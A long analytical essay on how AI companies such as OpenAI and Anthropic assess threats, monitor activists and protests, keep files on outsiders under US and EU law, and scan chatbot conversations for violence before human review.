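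In all of these studies, researchers scored people whose outcomes were already on record, which makes it tempting to mark an ambiguous post as "leakage" when its author went on to kill someone. None of the researchers in the review had scored people in advance and then tracked who became violent, so the false-positive rate in real use is unknown. Because attacks are so rare, even a fairly accurate tool would flag mostly harmless people. J. Reid Meloy, the lead developer of TRAP-18, co-wrote most of the validation studies and may receive royalties from sales of the tool.

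For a corporate analyst, missing information may be an even bigger problem. One of the reviewed studies used public sources to score 77 cases, and on average those sources lacked the information to score nine of the 18 indicators, even though the press and terrorism researchers had already covered the cases. An analyst with an anonymous account and a few posts will usually know less. She may miss an attacker if she treats every unknown indicator as absent, or flag a harmless person if she assumes the worst.

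*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) illustrates the difference between assessing a person in hindsight and assessing one live. The researchers found 13 of the 18 indicators in the man who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, including four that together suggest a high or imminent risk. Yet nobody had identified him as a threat before the attack. In the months beforehand, he avoided driving past the building because his leased car recorded its location. Much of the evidence for his high score emerged only after the murders.

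The evidence for WAVR-21 is more limited. Meloy and colleagues gave raters a day's training and had 11 of them score 12 real workplace cases. The raters' agreement on the overall risk of workplace violence was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers class this as fair to good. Agreement was poor on eight of the 21 items, including stalking or menacing behaviour (0.22) and things that hold a person back (0.23). The low score for things that hold a person back is worrying because that item is the main protection for someone who is angry but harmless.

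Meloy and colleagues blamed thin case files, a lack of variety among the cases and the small number of clinicians. The five psychologists agreed more closely on the overall risk, at about 0.65. But the study removed all information about what happened next, so it could measure agreement between raters but not their accuracy, and it gives no error rate. Two of its three authors profit from sales of the tool.

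The Buros Center, which publishes reviews of psychological tests, lists no reviews of the current edition of *Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk* (third edition, White and Meloy, 2016). It is at least feasible to test such a tool against outcomes, since *The Cawood Assessment Grid for Organizational (Workplace) Violence* (Cawood, Scalora and Viñas-Racionero, 2020) reports an initial test of a rival tool's predictive validity.

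### Ranking cases without predicting

Practitioners reply that critics are wrong to judge the tools by how well they predict violence. Guldimann and Meloy say TRAP-18 helps investigators decide which cases are most urgent, and they compare the work to protecting the patients most vulnerable to a disease without predicting which of them will fall ill. The Secret Service also says that threat assessment is not prediction. On this view, a checklist helps an analyst with 40 alarming messages decide which to read first.

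There is good evidence that structured tools help analysts judge risk. Amman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements in which these tools outperformed unstructured judgement. They also count 31 studies on TRAP-18 and its warning behaviours since the 2025 review's cut-off, but agree that the tool still needs studies that follow people forward in time.

Ranking people still involves prediction, because putting one man ahead of another makes sense only if he is more likely to attack, or likely to do more harm. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledged this in 2000, when they described an investigation as partly "an effort to predict specific future violence". Errors do less harm when scores are used only for ranking, since little is lost if an analyst reads a harmless man's email a few hours early. If a score leads to a police visit, the company needs much stronger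 evidence, and Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues advise against basing important security decisions on these tools alone.

### Three incidents in San Francisco

The Wall Street Journal found three 2026 incidents at Anthropic in San Francisco police records, and they show how the method might work on live cases. The published facts are too few to score the incidents properly, but an analyst probably has little more on the first day.

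On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man followed an employee through a badge-controlled door into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

Fein and Vossekuil's approach would put this man near the top, because he had got past security while looking for a particular person. A team that ranked cases by how violent the language was might put him last, since he threatened nobody. He may have heard about a real plot, which was plausible that week, or been delusional, or been describing his own intentions in the hope that someone would stop him. The team therefore needed to investigate both the man and his warning. Anthropic tells its guards to calm people down and not to detain them. That seems right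 here, since a frightened man is unlikely to explain what he knows, but he could have left before anyone learned his name, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

Also in April, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children. He called it "punishment" for the theft of his work. Police recorded the case under terroristic threats but did not arrest him, and he denied really wanting to hurt people.

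Under TRAP-18, a post like this would count as leakage or a direct threat, depending on where he put it, and either is enough for active management. He also had a grievance. His use of a false name is ambiguous. He might have applied under it to get inside Anthropic if he already believed the company had robbed him, but if he became angry only after applying, he might just have been embarrassed about his record. His denial shouldn't count for much, since a dangerous man and a harmless one would both make it. His movements and any attempt to find employees' homes would be better evidence.

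The third man was the customer from Oklahoma who threatened to bring a pistol to Anthropic's office over a refund. He had been unable to reach a human about it. The company's security officials reported him to the police in June.

WAVR-21 suits this case better than TRAP-18, because the man had a complaint and no apparent ideology. He had stated a motive, a weapon and a destination, which was reason enough to call the police. But he was more than a thousand miles away, and his threat depended on a problem that Anthropic could solve. An analyst would want to know whether he owned a pistol and had booked any travel. The Secret Service advises police to redirect the motives for violence as well as guard against it, and that would have been unusually easy here, so somebody should also have called him about the refund, if he was owed one.

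The last two cases illustrate a difficulty with TRAP-18. It treats a direct threat as enough on its own to call for active management, yet Guldimann and Meloy report that direct threats have not emerged as an important warning sign for lone-actor terrorism. In the study of 33 attackers and 23 other people of concern, the attackers were less likely to have made a direct threat. A company still can't ignore a man who says he is bringing a pistol, but if it gives every threat the same priority, angry customers could take up the time it needs for someone like the man in the lobby.

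None of the three is known to have hurt anyone. That doesn't prove that Anthropic judged them correctly, because the same could be true of a dangerous man whom the company had deterred.

### Opening, keeping and deleting files

Anthropic's spokesman described its person-of-interest process as a way to "track concerning behavior over time". An analyst can better judge a fourth email that mentions a new gun if the first three are on file. But the company also keeps files on people who sent one concerning email and never wrote again.

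The Secret Service recommends a low threshold for opening a case, so grievances and worrying social media posts can be grounds for one, as well as crimes. That advice is for police units, which must respect constitutional limits that mostly don't bind private companies. A company that copied the low threshold without adopting limits of its own could collect information on people whom a police unit would have to leave alone.

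Some public bodies set a stricter standard. Under its *Privacy Policy*, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, where police agencies pool intelligence, collects or keeps information on a person only to check a tip or when there is reasonable suspicion of a crime or a criminal plan. A company could reasonably adopt a similar rule. A message would justify a brief check if it showed both an interest in a particular person or place and some sign of possible harm. A lasting file would require more, such as a threat, an unexplained visit, an attempt to get a weapon or other signs of preparation, and harsh criticism would never be enough.

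Fein and Vossekuil advise keeping the files of closed cases for at least several years, because people sometimes reappear and the old file shows whether they have changed. But a new analyst may take the file's existence as evidence that the person is dangerous, even if the previous analyst found nothing. One compromise would be to give every file an expiry date, set much earlier for people the team has cleared, and require a written reason to extend it. It would also help if analysts recorded protective factors and gaps in the evidence, as OpenAI wants them to, because a file that contains only alarming facts is difficult to close.

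Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish rules on any of this, and no other AI developer is known to do so. Publishing rules would not be enough by itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce published a notice describing whose records its threat-management division held, but the notice let the division open files at its own discretion. Still, published rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Without them, someone an analyst has mistaken for another person might not learn of the error until a guard turns them away.

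## When does watching for threats become watching protest?

A protest can matter to a security team even when no protester is dangerous, because a crowd can block an exit or surround a car. OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised for analysts whose work would include following activism. Whether that is ordinary security or surveillance of critics depends a good deal on whether the analysts record the time and place of a march or the marchers' names.

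### The investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed accusation appeared on 9 September 2026 in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning US magazine. Boguslaw (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* that the company was building an extensive system to monitor people who oppose the rapid development of AI. Boguslaw also accused Anthropic of a "pre-crime" approach, which meant trying to predict incidents and sometimes reporting people to the police before they commit a crime. The evidence about protest came from a job advertisement and a podcast interview.

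In August, Anthropic advertised for an enterprise intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year. The specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and the advertisement lists activism among those threats, just after terrorism and crime. The advertisement for the more senior enterprise lead has almost the same list, but the lead would only identify, assess and track the threats. The specialist would also investigate them and research specific "actors". An actor could be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or the organiser of a march, so the wording leaves room for files on individual activists, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has any.

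In the 2025 podcast, two Anthropic security managers talked to the chief executive of Samdesk, which supplies Anthropic with alerts. One of them described an executive's trip to a large city the year before. Samdesk had warned the team about a planned protest, then gave it about an hour's notice when the organisers moved the protest earlier because of a permit problem. Staff planned a different route and took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. The manager said that without that hour, the executives would have run "right into the heart of the disruption".

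The remarks that Boguslaw quoted are good evidence that Anthropic tracks protests near its executives. They don't show that the protest was about AI or that anyone at Anthropic identified any protesters, so they are weak evidence that the company tracks its opponents. The managers were guests of a supplier with a product to sell, which may have made the hour sound more critical than it was.

"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term. The closest the interview comes to it is a manager's remark that the goal "would be" to move from reacting to information towards "predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". The manager was describing an aspiration, and was talking about threats rather than activism. Prediction is also a routine part of security work, as when a bodyguard plans a route. Still, it is worrying for a security team to use the word "predictive" about people, because so little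 is known about false alarms in threat assessment.

Boguslaw's main example of a report to the police involved a frustrated user rather than a protester. He had told Claude about buying a rifle and having Dario Amodei in his sights.

Some outlets changed the story's claims as it spread. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that the advertised job would use a "pre-crime" approach, although Boguslaw had applied the phrase to the company and the advertisement contains nothing like it. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Anthropic nella bufera* went further and said in its headline that Anthropic had reported anti-AI activists to the police, but Boguslaw did not identify any activist whom Anthropic had reported.

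Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment before publication. According to TecnoAndroid, the company later rejected the headline and framing. It said it was not building a predictive system to monitor activists, had never claimed to be, and had a normal physical security function like that of any large company with staff around the world. It did not dispute the wording of the advertisement, but said activism was only one of many categories of risk that such a team follows.

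The denial seems right about the podcast, where the manager was not discussing activists when he used the word "predictive". But Anthropic has not answered the main question, which is whether it follows activism as a category by reading event listings or by keeping a page on every organiser in the Bay Area.

OpenAI has received less criticism for a similar job advertisement. Its protective intelligence analyst would research "geopolitical, social, activist, and other emerging developments that may create physical security risks". This wording is somewhat better than Anthropic's, which lists activism itself as a threat, because it covers activism only if it may create a physical risk. However, OpenAI also wanted the analyst to assess "violent or disruptive" threats, and sit-ins are meant to disrupt. The analyst would also manage collections of open-source material so that colleagues could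 find it more easily, which suggests that the team keeps at least some of what it gathers.

### Ordinary event security

There is a good defence of what Anthropic did for its travelling executive. Hotels, embassies and sports teams want to know whether a march will close the street outside. Organisers usually advertise a public protest, and a permit application gives officials the time and route. A security team that uses this information to choose a different door has not intruded on anyone's privacy, and it has probably reduced the chance of a scuffle between a bodyguard and a protester.

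Brian Merchant, a technology journalist quoted by Common Dreams, mocked the idea of a company developing real-time surveillance to help its executives find a service exit and avoid the public. His criticism is fair, because executives who never meet their critics may underestimate how many they have. But the right to protest doesn't include a right to corner a particular person, and the protesters could still demonstrate in the street, in front of their audience and any cameras they had attracted.

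The defence is weaker when it relies on the practice being normal. Many large companies monitor activism, and some have done it badly. The defence also covers only the time, place and size of an event, which help people decide which door to use. An analyst who matches faces in photographs to social media accounts after the march isn't serving that purpose.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

Some activists, or former activists, frighten the people who work with them. On the morning of 21 November 2025, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. Wired reported that OpenAI told employees to stay inside, and that a voice on a police radio recording said the man might have bought weapons and might go to other OpenAI sites. Staff who left later had to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's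 logo.

An internal message linked the man to Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, the message said he had expressed interest in physically harming employees and had previously been on site. But a senior member of the security team told staff that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking measured precautions, Techdirt reported, citing Wired.

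Stop AI published its own account the next day. It said the man had assaulted a fellow member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him and told the police about its concerns. On the Friday morning, other members found his home unlocked and empty, and the group alerted security staff at the major AI companies. It said it knew of no specific threat.

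If this account is right, the "threat" in the headlines may have been partly or wholly the group's own warning, which grew more definite as people passed it on. Wilkins wrote that the man had reportedly gone missing after making violent threats. A frightened colleague's belief that someone might buy a gun is a good reason to lock a door, but it is not a threat by that person. No attack followed. According to Fortune (2026), the man was still missing in mid-April 2026, when the firebomb at Sam Altman's house brought Stop AI back into the news and the group repeated that it had removed him in 2025.

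OpenAI was right to lock the offices. The man knew the site, people close to him were afraid of what he might do, and the company lost only a few hours by doing so. The case also supports keeping a file on him, with a photograph for the front desk.

This case does much less to justify monitoring Stop AI as a whole. By the group's account, the decisive information came from other activists, who saw him change and reported it by phone. No alert service would have detected that argument about money. Companies that treat every member of a protest group as a suspect risk losing this kind of help, because people are less likely to call a security team they believe is investigating them. OpenAI's message also unfortunately described the man as being from Stop AI after the group said it had expelled him, so employees could easily have thought the group was behind the threat.

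Stop AI's other activities are harder to classify. Fortune reported that another of its founders went to jail in December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. In November a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A bodyguard has to treat a stranger walking towards Altman on stage as an emergency until it proves not to be one. But serving a subpoena is lawful, and once Altman had it there was little reason to keep investigating the person who delivered it.

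### A workable line

"Monitoring activists" can mean following events, keeping files on named people, infiltrating groups, or passing information to the police. These activities intrude on people to very different degrees, so each needs its own rule.

A company should be free to track protest events. Its security team needs to know the time, the route, the likely turnout, and whether earlier protests by the same organisers blocked doors or ended in fights. It rarely needs names, beyond a contact for the organisers, and it can delete most of its notes within a few weeks. Anthropic's rerouting of its executive is well within this rule, at least as the manager described it.

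A company should keep a lasting file on an activist only if his conduct suggests physical harm, the same standard it should apply to anybody else. Belonging to a group or attending rallies shouldn't count. Civil disobedience is harder to judge, because someone who chains himself to OpenAI's door has broken the law and may well return. The guards reasonably want his photograph and a copy of any court order against him, but they don't need his friends' names or his political views. The company could delete this small file when the order expires.

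Infiltration means getting into a group's private meetings or chats under false pretences, for example by asking to join from an account in an invented name. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done this. Companies should rule it out because it exposes the private opinions of everyone in the group to watch perhaps one person, and because it damages the trust that made Stop AI's warning possible.

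An attacker's plans are more likely to appear in a private chat than in a press release, which is an argument for undercover monitoring. But an undercover analyst in PauseAI's forum would probably have learned very little from the posts of the man later accused of attacking Altman's house. If there is real evidence that a group is planning an attack, the police can investigate under binding rules, and a judge can refuse them a warrant.

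Passing information to the police deserves the most caution, because they can search a home or arrest someone, so a mistaken file does far more damage in their hands. It is harmless to tell them that 300 people will gather outside the office at noon, but not to send them a list of who those people are. A sensible rule would let the company share a person's name only when the evidence would also justify keeping a lasting file on them, and would require it to send that evidence with the name. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

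The same caution should apply to sharing information with other companies. Anthropic expected its enterprise lead to manage relationships with "industry peers" as well as with law enforcement. A warning about a man with a gun should reach every AI office in the city within minutes. But if companies routinely share the names of troublesome activists, someone misjudged by one analyst could be shut out by several companies without knowing why.

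Boguslaw's longer-term worry about sharing was that if the US government designated AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, the developers would receive more intelligence from federal agencies and might influence how those agencies see the industry's opponents. People who object to a data centre could then be labelled extremists. This is speculation, and Boguslaw presented it only as a risk. It is plausible, though, because an agency that relies on companies to describe threats to their own buildings will tend to see those threats as the companies do.

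### eBay and Amazon

The worst known case of a US technology company's security staff turning on critics took place at eBay. In 2019 a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, ran a newsletter for online sellers, and its frequent criticism of eBay infuriated senior executives. The chief executive texted the head of communications about the need to "take her down", meaning the newsletter's editor. Members of the security team then sent the couple live cockroaches, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. Some flew to Massachusetts, followed the couple, and planned to fix a tracking device to their car.

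All seven people charged pleaded guilty. The senior director of safety and security received the longest sentence, 57 months in prison. In January 2024 eBay admitted what its staff had done and agreed to pay $3 million, the maximum fine for the six felony charges against it, which included stalking, witness tampering and obstruction of justice. Based on its 2023 revenue, eBay takes in that amount in less than three hours. The company also accepted an independent compliance monitor for three years, and in return prosecutors deferred the case against it. An internal inquiry found that the chief executive's messages were inappropriate but found no evidence that he had known about the campaign in advance, and prosecutors did not charge him.

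A rule against opening files on mere critics would have covered this couple, who had threatened nobody, but it might not have protected them. According to prosecutors, the staff who went to Natick carried false documents that described the couple as "Persons of Interest" who had threatened eBay executives, in case the police stopped them. Staff could get around the rule by fabricating a threat in the same way, so a company also needs someone outside the security department, and preferably outside the chief executive's control, to read the original messages in a sample of files and check that they contain what the analyst claims.

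The eBay case also makes it important that OpenAI's advertisement wanted the analyst to work with several other departments, including communications and government relations. This has innocent uses, such as preparing a statement during an emergency, but those departments have their own interest in critics. Telling the press office that a protest may block the entrance is security work, but the analyst should refuse if the press office asks what a hostile blogger has been posting lately.

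Amazon's case is less lurid and probably closer to what AI developers might drift into. In November 2020 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published leaked reports from Amazon's security operations centre, mostly from 2019. Analysts had recorded the dates, places and turnout of strikes and leafleting at European warehouses. They also tracked how many workers attended union meetings and followed environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Fridays for Future on social media. Amazon had placed operatives from the Pinkerton detective agency in a Polish warehouse too, although according to the documents this was because of suspected cheating in recruitment, not union activity.

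Amazon replied that, like any responsible company, it used security to keep its employees, buildings and stock safe, and that it acted lawfully. It denied using contractors to gather intelligence on warehouse workers. The leak does not seem to have led to any prosecution.

Much of this looks like event monitoring, since a team planning for a protest needs roughly a date, a place and a headcount. But a company can collect the same details for reasons other than safety. A union meeting may cost the company money, but it doesn't physically endanger anyone, and counting who attends helps managers more than guards. (Labour law also limits the monitoring of employees.) Event monitoring should therefore also require that the company collect the information to keep people and property safe and not pass it to anyone who wants it for another reason.

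Two months before the leak, Amazon had advertised for intelligence analysts to track "labor organizing threats" against the company. After a public outcry, it withdrew the advertisements and said they had described the job wrongly. Anthropic, however, stood by including activism in its list. That is more candid, but a small change of wording would improve the list. "Violence or property damage connected with protest" would cover nearly everything a guard has to worry about without including peaceful protesters.

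### The law on files about outsiders

The First Amendment protects speech and assembly only from the government, so it doesn't stop a company from keeping a file on someone for protesting. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court repeated that a private body counts as part of the government only in a few situations, such as when the government compels it to act or acts jointly with it. If detectives asked a company to plant someone in a protest group and report back, a court might well apply the First Amendment to the company too. A report that the company made to the police on its own initiative would not normally make the First Amendment apply.

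Even the government has a good deal of legal freedom to monitor protest. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters sued over an Army programme that collected information on lawful political activity. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs had shown only that the programme discouraged them from speaking, not that it had harmed them or was about to.

California gives outsiders somewhat more protection. Its constitution contains a right to privacy, and its highest court held in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) that people can enforce that right against private organisations. They must show a serious invasion of privacy they could reasonably expect, and the organisation can argue that it had a good enough reason. Members of an invitation-only chat therefore have a better claim than someone who gives a speech outside OpenAI's office,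 who can't expect much privacy in the speech. California also makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so an infiltrator with a hidden microphone could face prosecution.

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the state's main law on personal data. Despite its name, it covers any Californian whose information a large business holds, whether or not that person is a customer. It lets people ask what the business has about them and have errors corrected. For someone in a security file, though, the exemptions remove much of its force:

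- Information that a person has lawfully made available to the general public falls outside the act. This takes in most of the open-source intelligence that an analyst would collect on an activist.

- The right to deletion applies only to information that the business collected from the person directly, such as an email to an executive. A business can refuse even then if it reasonably needs the information to ensure people's physical safety.

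- The act gives extra protection to "sensitive" information, which includes religious beliefs and union membership but does not mention political opinions.

The right to see a file may be stronger than the right to erase it. In 2022 California's attorney general advised that a company's own inferences about a person can count as personal information even if they rest on public sources. An activist could therefore be entitled to read an analyst's note that she is "likely to escalate", unless legal privilege protects it. But she would have to suspect that the file exists before she could ask for it. If the company ignored her request, she generally could not sue, because the state's privacy act allows private lawsuits only over data breaches and leaves other violations to regulators. The act also doesn't cover residents of other states, so the customer from Oklahoma who threatened Anthropic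 over a refund could not use it to find out what Anthropic wrote about him.

European law starts from the opposite presumption. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies with offices in the European Union, and to companies elsewhere that monitor people's behaviour there. It would cover a file that OpenAI's Paris office kept on a French activist, and probably one that an analyst in San Francisco compiled about her.

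The GDPR bans processing data that reveals political opinions unless a specific exception applies. A company's legitimate interest in security can justify handling ordinary personal data, but it is not one of these exceptions. The exception most useful to a security team covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". An activist's own public post would normally qualify. A stranger's photograph of her in a crowd is more doubtful, because the EU's Court of Justice has read the exception narrowly and looks for a clear choice by the person herself to make the information public. The exception for legal claims could help a company seeking a court order against a trespasser.

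When a company gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, the GDPR also generally requires it to tell that person within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the file. That exception makes sense for someone who seems to be planning an attack and might hide the evidence or act sooner if told. It would be much harder to invoke for the organiser of a peaceful march, and if a company can't explain why telling her would be dangerous, it probably has no good reason to keep the file.

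In 2021 France's data protection authority enforced this rule against Monsanto, the pesticide maker, fining it €400,000 over a list of more than 200 politicians, journalists, campaigners and others involved in the debate on the weedkiller glyphosate. A public relations firm had compiled the list and scored people on factors such as their influence and support for Monsanto. The regulator accepted that a company may keep such a list for lobbying and does not always need consent. Monsanto's main offence was failing to tell the people on the list, who found out only when journalists exposed it in 2019.

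An activist in Paris can ask OpenAI whether it holds a file on her and request a copy. The company normally has a month to reply.

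## How does a threat typed into a chatbot reach a human reviewer?

A trust-and-safety team starts with private conversations, whereas an analyst who studies outsiders usually starts with an email or a public post. There are far too many conversations for people to read, so software scans them and picks out the few that a person should see. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows monitoring of "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse, so in principle the scan can cover everything.

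### The automated scan

Most of the scanning relies on classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to break a particular rule. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT when a certain nightclub is busiest, and then how to get a rifle past the doormen. A classifier for violence might give the first question a low score and the two questions together a high one. If the score passes a set level, called the detection threshold, the system flags the chat for review. That threshold is much lower than the referral threshold for telling the police.

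According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company combines classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching works well for finding known child-abuse images but poorly for finding threats, because people usually put a threat in their own words.

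According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are copies of Claude with special instructions or extra training, and each checks for one kind of violation while the conversation continues. Before any person sees the chat, a classifier can cause the system to add instructions that steer Claude's next answer or, in a narrow set of cases, to stop Claude from answering.

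OpenAI said in April 2026 that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, although it describes using this method to detect hacking and similar misuse, not violence.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's system flagged the statements, and a human review team read them and told law enforcement. Court records list a felony charge on 30 September, four days after the first alleged statement. Investigators wrote that the platform monitors for "key phrases", which is probably a simplification, since Anthropic's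 classifiers are language models and not just lists of words.

### What the reviewer decides

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes the reviewers of threats to others as a "small team" trained in the company's usage rules and able to ban accounts. The April 2026 statement adds that reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

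In the nightclub case, a reviewer who reads the user's earlier chats might find that he has spent a month writing a thriller, or that his former girlfriend works behind the bar. Those chats may also contain questions about his health or his marriage. The reviewer needs the context to avoid a mistake, but reading it is the most intrusive part of the process.

The reviewer can dismiss the case, act against the account or pass it on for a closer look. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, most problem content usually leads to a warning or a blocked answer, and rarely to a ban. OpenAI has a stricter "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence, and it tries to ban a violator's other accounts and prevent new ones.

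Bans don't always keep a user out. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public, its vice-president of global policy told the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). Even when a ban succeeds in stopping the company's chatbot from helping with an attack, the user may move to another chatbot, where the reviewers know nothing about him.

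When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further. They assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. Protective intelligence analysts do similar behavioural threat assessments, but they can check a stranger's story against office camera footage, while a chatbot reviewer may have little beyond what the user typed.

Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI says in *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* that it "may" notify users of its reasons, but it doesn't promise to. Appeals don't help the thriller writer, because he has received no penalty and may never learn that a stranger read his chats.

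### Who may read chats, and how long they last

OpenAI lets authorised staff read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Outside service providers bound by confidentiality obligations may read them for the same reasons. OpenAI says it logs all access.

Anthropic describes a narrower rule. By default, its employees cannot read a consumer's chats unless the user shares them as feedback or the company needs them to enforce its usage rules. In an enforcement case, only designated trust-and-safety staff may read them, and only if they need to. Under the companies' stated rules, a threat typed into ChatGPT is therefore more likely than one typed into Claude to reach someone who doesn't work for the company.

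OpenAI can keep a chat for up to 30 days after a user deletes it, or longer if security or legal obligations require it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The document gives no fixed limit for flagged chats. OpenAI may also keep "temporary" chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, so using that setting does not rule out review.

Anthropic normally deletes chats on the same 30-day schedule. But if its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* page. It may keep chats longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to combat violations.

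Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its retention periods, but they depend on the automated flag, and Anthropic doesn't mention a shorter period for chats that a reviewer has cleared. Read literally, the rule would let the company keep a novelist's murder scene for two years and a score marking it as a violation for seven. Engineers need false alarms to improve a classifier, but they could use them without the novelist's name. It would be fairer to remove the link to the account once a reviewer dismisses the case.

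### Business customers

The main exemptions are for businesses that use the models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model. By default, OpenAI may keep API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. Customers can apply to have their content left out of these logs. If OpenAI approves, those customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

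Suppose a bank runs its customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model under a zero-retention agreement, and a customer types that he is going to shoot the branch manager. OpenAI's reviewers would not normally see the message, so someone at the bank would have to notice it.

Employees who chat through a workplace subscription are not necessarily exempt from data retention. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists zero retention as an option on the API platform, while other business plans have their own retention settings. Anthropic applies standard retention to its workplace chat service.

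Software still checks the exempt customers' traffic. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* announced a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can see the details and choose whether to share them.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because it has a legal duty to report such material. It can also withdraw the exemption from a particular customer, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

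Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic required even zero-retention customers to accept 30 days' data storage from 9 June if they wanted to use its most capable models. The company argued that some attacks show up only across many requests. Businesses objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until Anthropic introduced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity.

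That dispute was mainly about hackers and spies, but it left large companies with a protection that ordinary Claude subscribers can't get. Extending it to everyone would be difficult because a reviewer can't tell from an alert labeled only "violence, high severity" whether the user is planning a murder or writing about one.

### Self-harm

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. ChatGPT instead directs users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

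A person may still read the chat. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults nominate a contact. ChatGPT first tells the user that the company may notify this contact. A small trained team reviews the situation, and the contact may then get a brief message.

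Anthropic's standard response is automatic. Its protocol for suicide and self-harm describes a detection system that shows the user a banner with crisis services, even when the conversation is about fiction with those themes. Using the services has no consequences for the account, and Anthropic doesn't send the chats to helplines, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. A novelist who sees the banner by mistake can dismiss it. Because a false alarm does so little harm, Anthropic can reasonably set the detection threshold low, but a low threshold would be reckless in a system that called the police automatically.

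One argument for keeping the police out of self-harm cases is that the person in danger is the user, who has some claim to decide who else should know, whereas the staff of the nightclub have no say and no warning. This is a better argument than the difficulty of predicting self-harm. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a workshop in March 2026, rates the power of any assessment to predict real-world suicide or self-harm as low, but the tools for assessing violence have a similar weakness.

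Some users threaten both themselves and someone else. If a man writes that he will kill his wife and then himself, the privacy argument against referring self-harm cases shouldn't prevent a referral, because his wife's life is also at risk.

### Threats against the company itself

Anthropic notified the police about the user who threatened Dario Amodei in a Claude chat on 14 August 2026, but no arrest or charge followed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. It is unclear whether the trust-and-safety team also told corporate security. Warning the police but not the bodyguards would be negligent, so the teams very probably have some way to share threats. The company could pass on anything from a name and a one-line warning to months of conversation.

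Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's access rules for consumer chats mention corporate security, so it is also unclear whether corporate security staff can search chats themselves. Anthropic's rule seems to exclude this, since it reserves enforcement reviews for designated trust-and-safety staff. OpenAI's wording is looser, and a security analyst looking into a threat to an executive could argue that the search counted as "investigating abuse or a security incident".

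This matters because a search could start with a person instead of a threat. An analyst in protective intelligence who has a file on a man sending odd emails to an executive would want to know what he asked ChatGPT last night. A security chief with a grudge against a journalist might want to know what she asked it, and the eBay case shows that such grudges can lead to harassment.

The companies should let reviewers report any specific threat to corporate security, but should not let corporate security search chats. A security analyst with real evidence of a planned attack could ask a reviewer to check the account, and the company should keep a record of the request.

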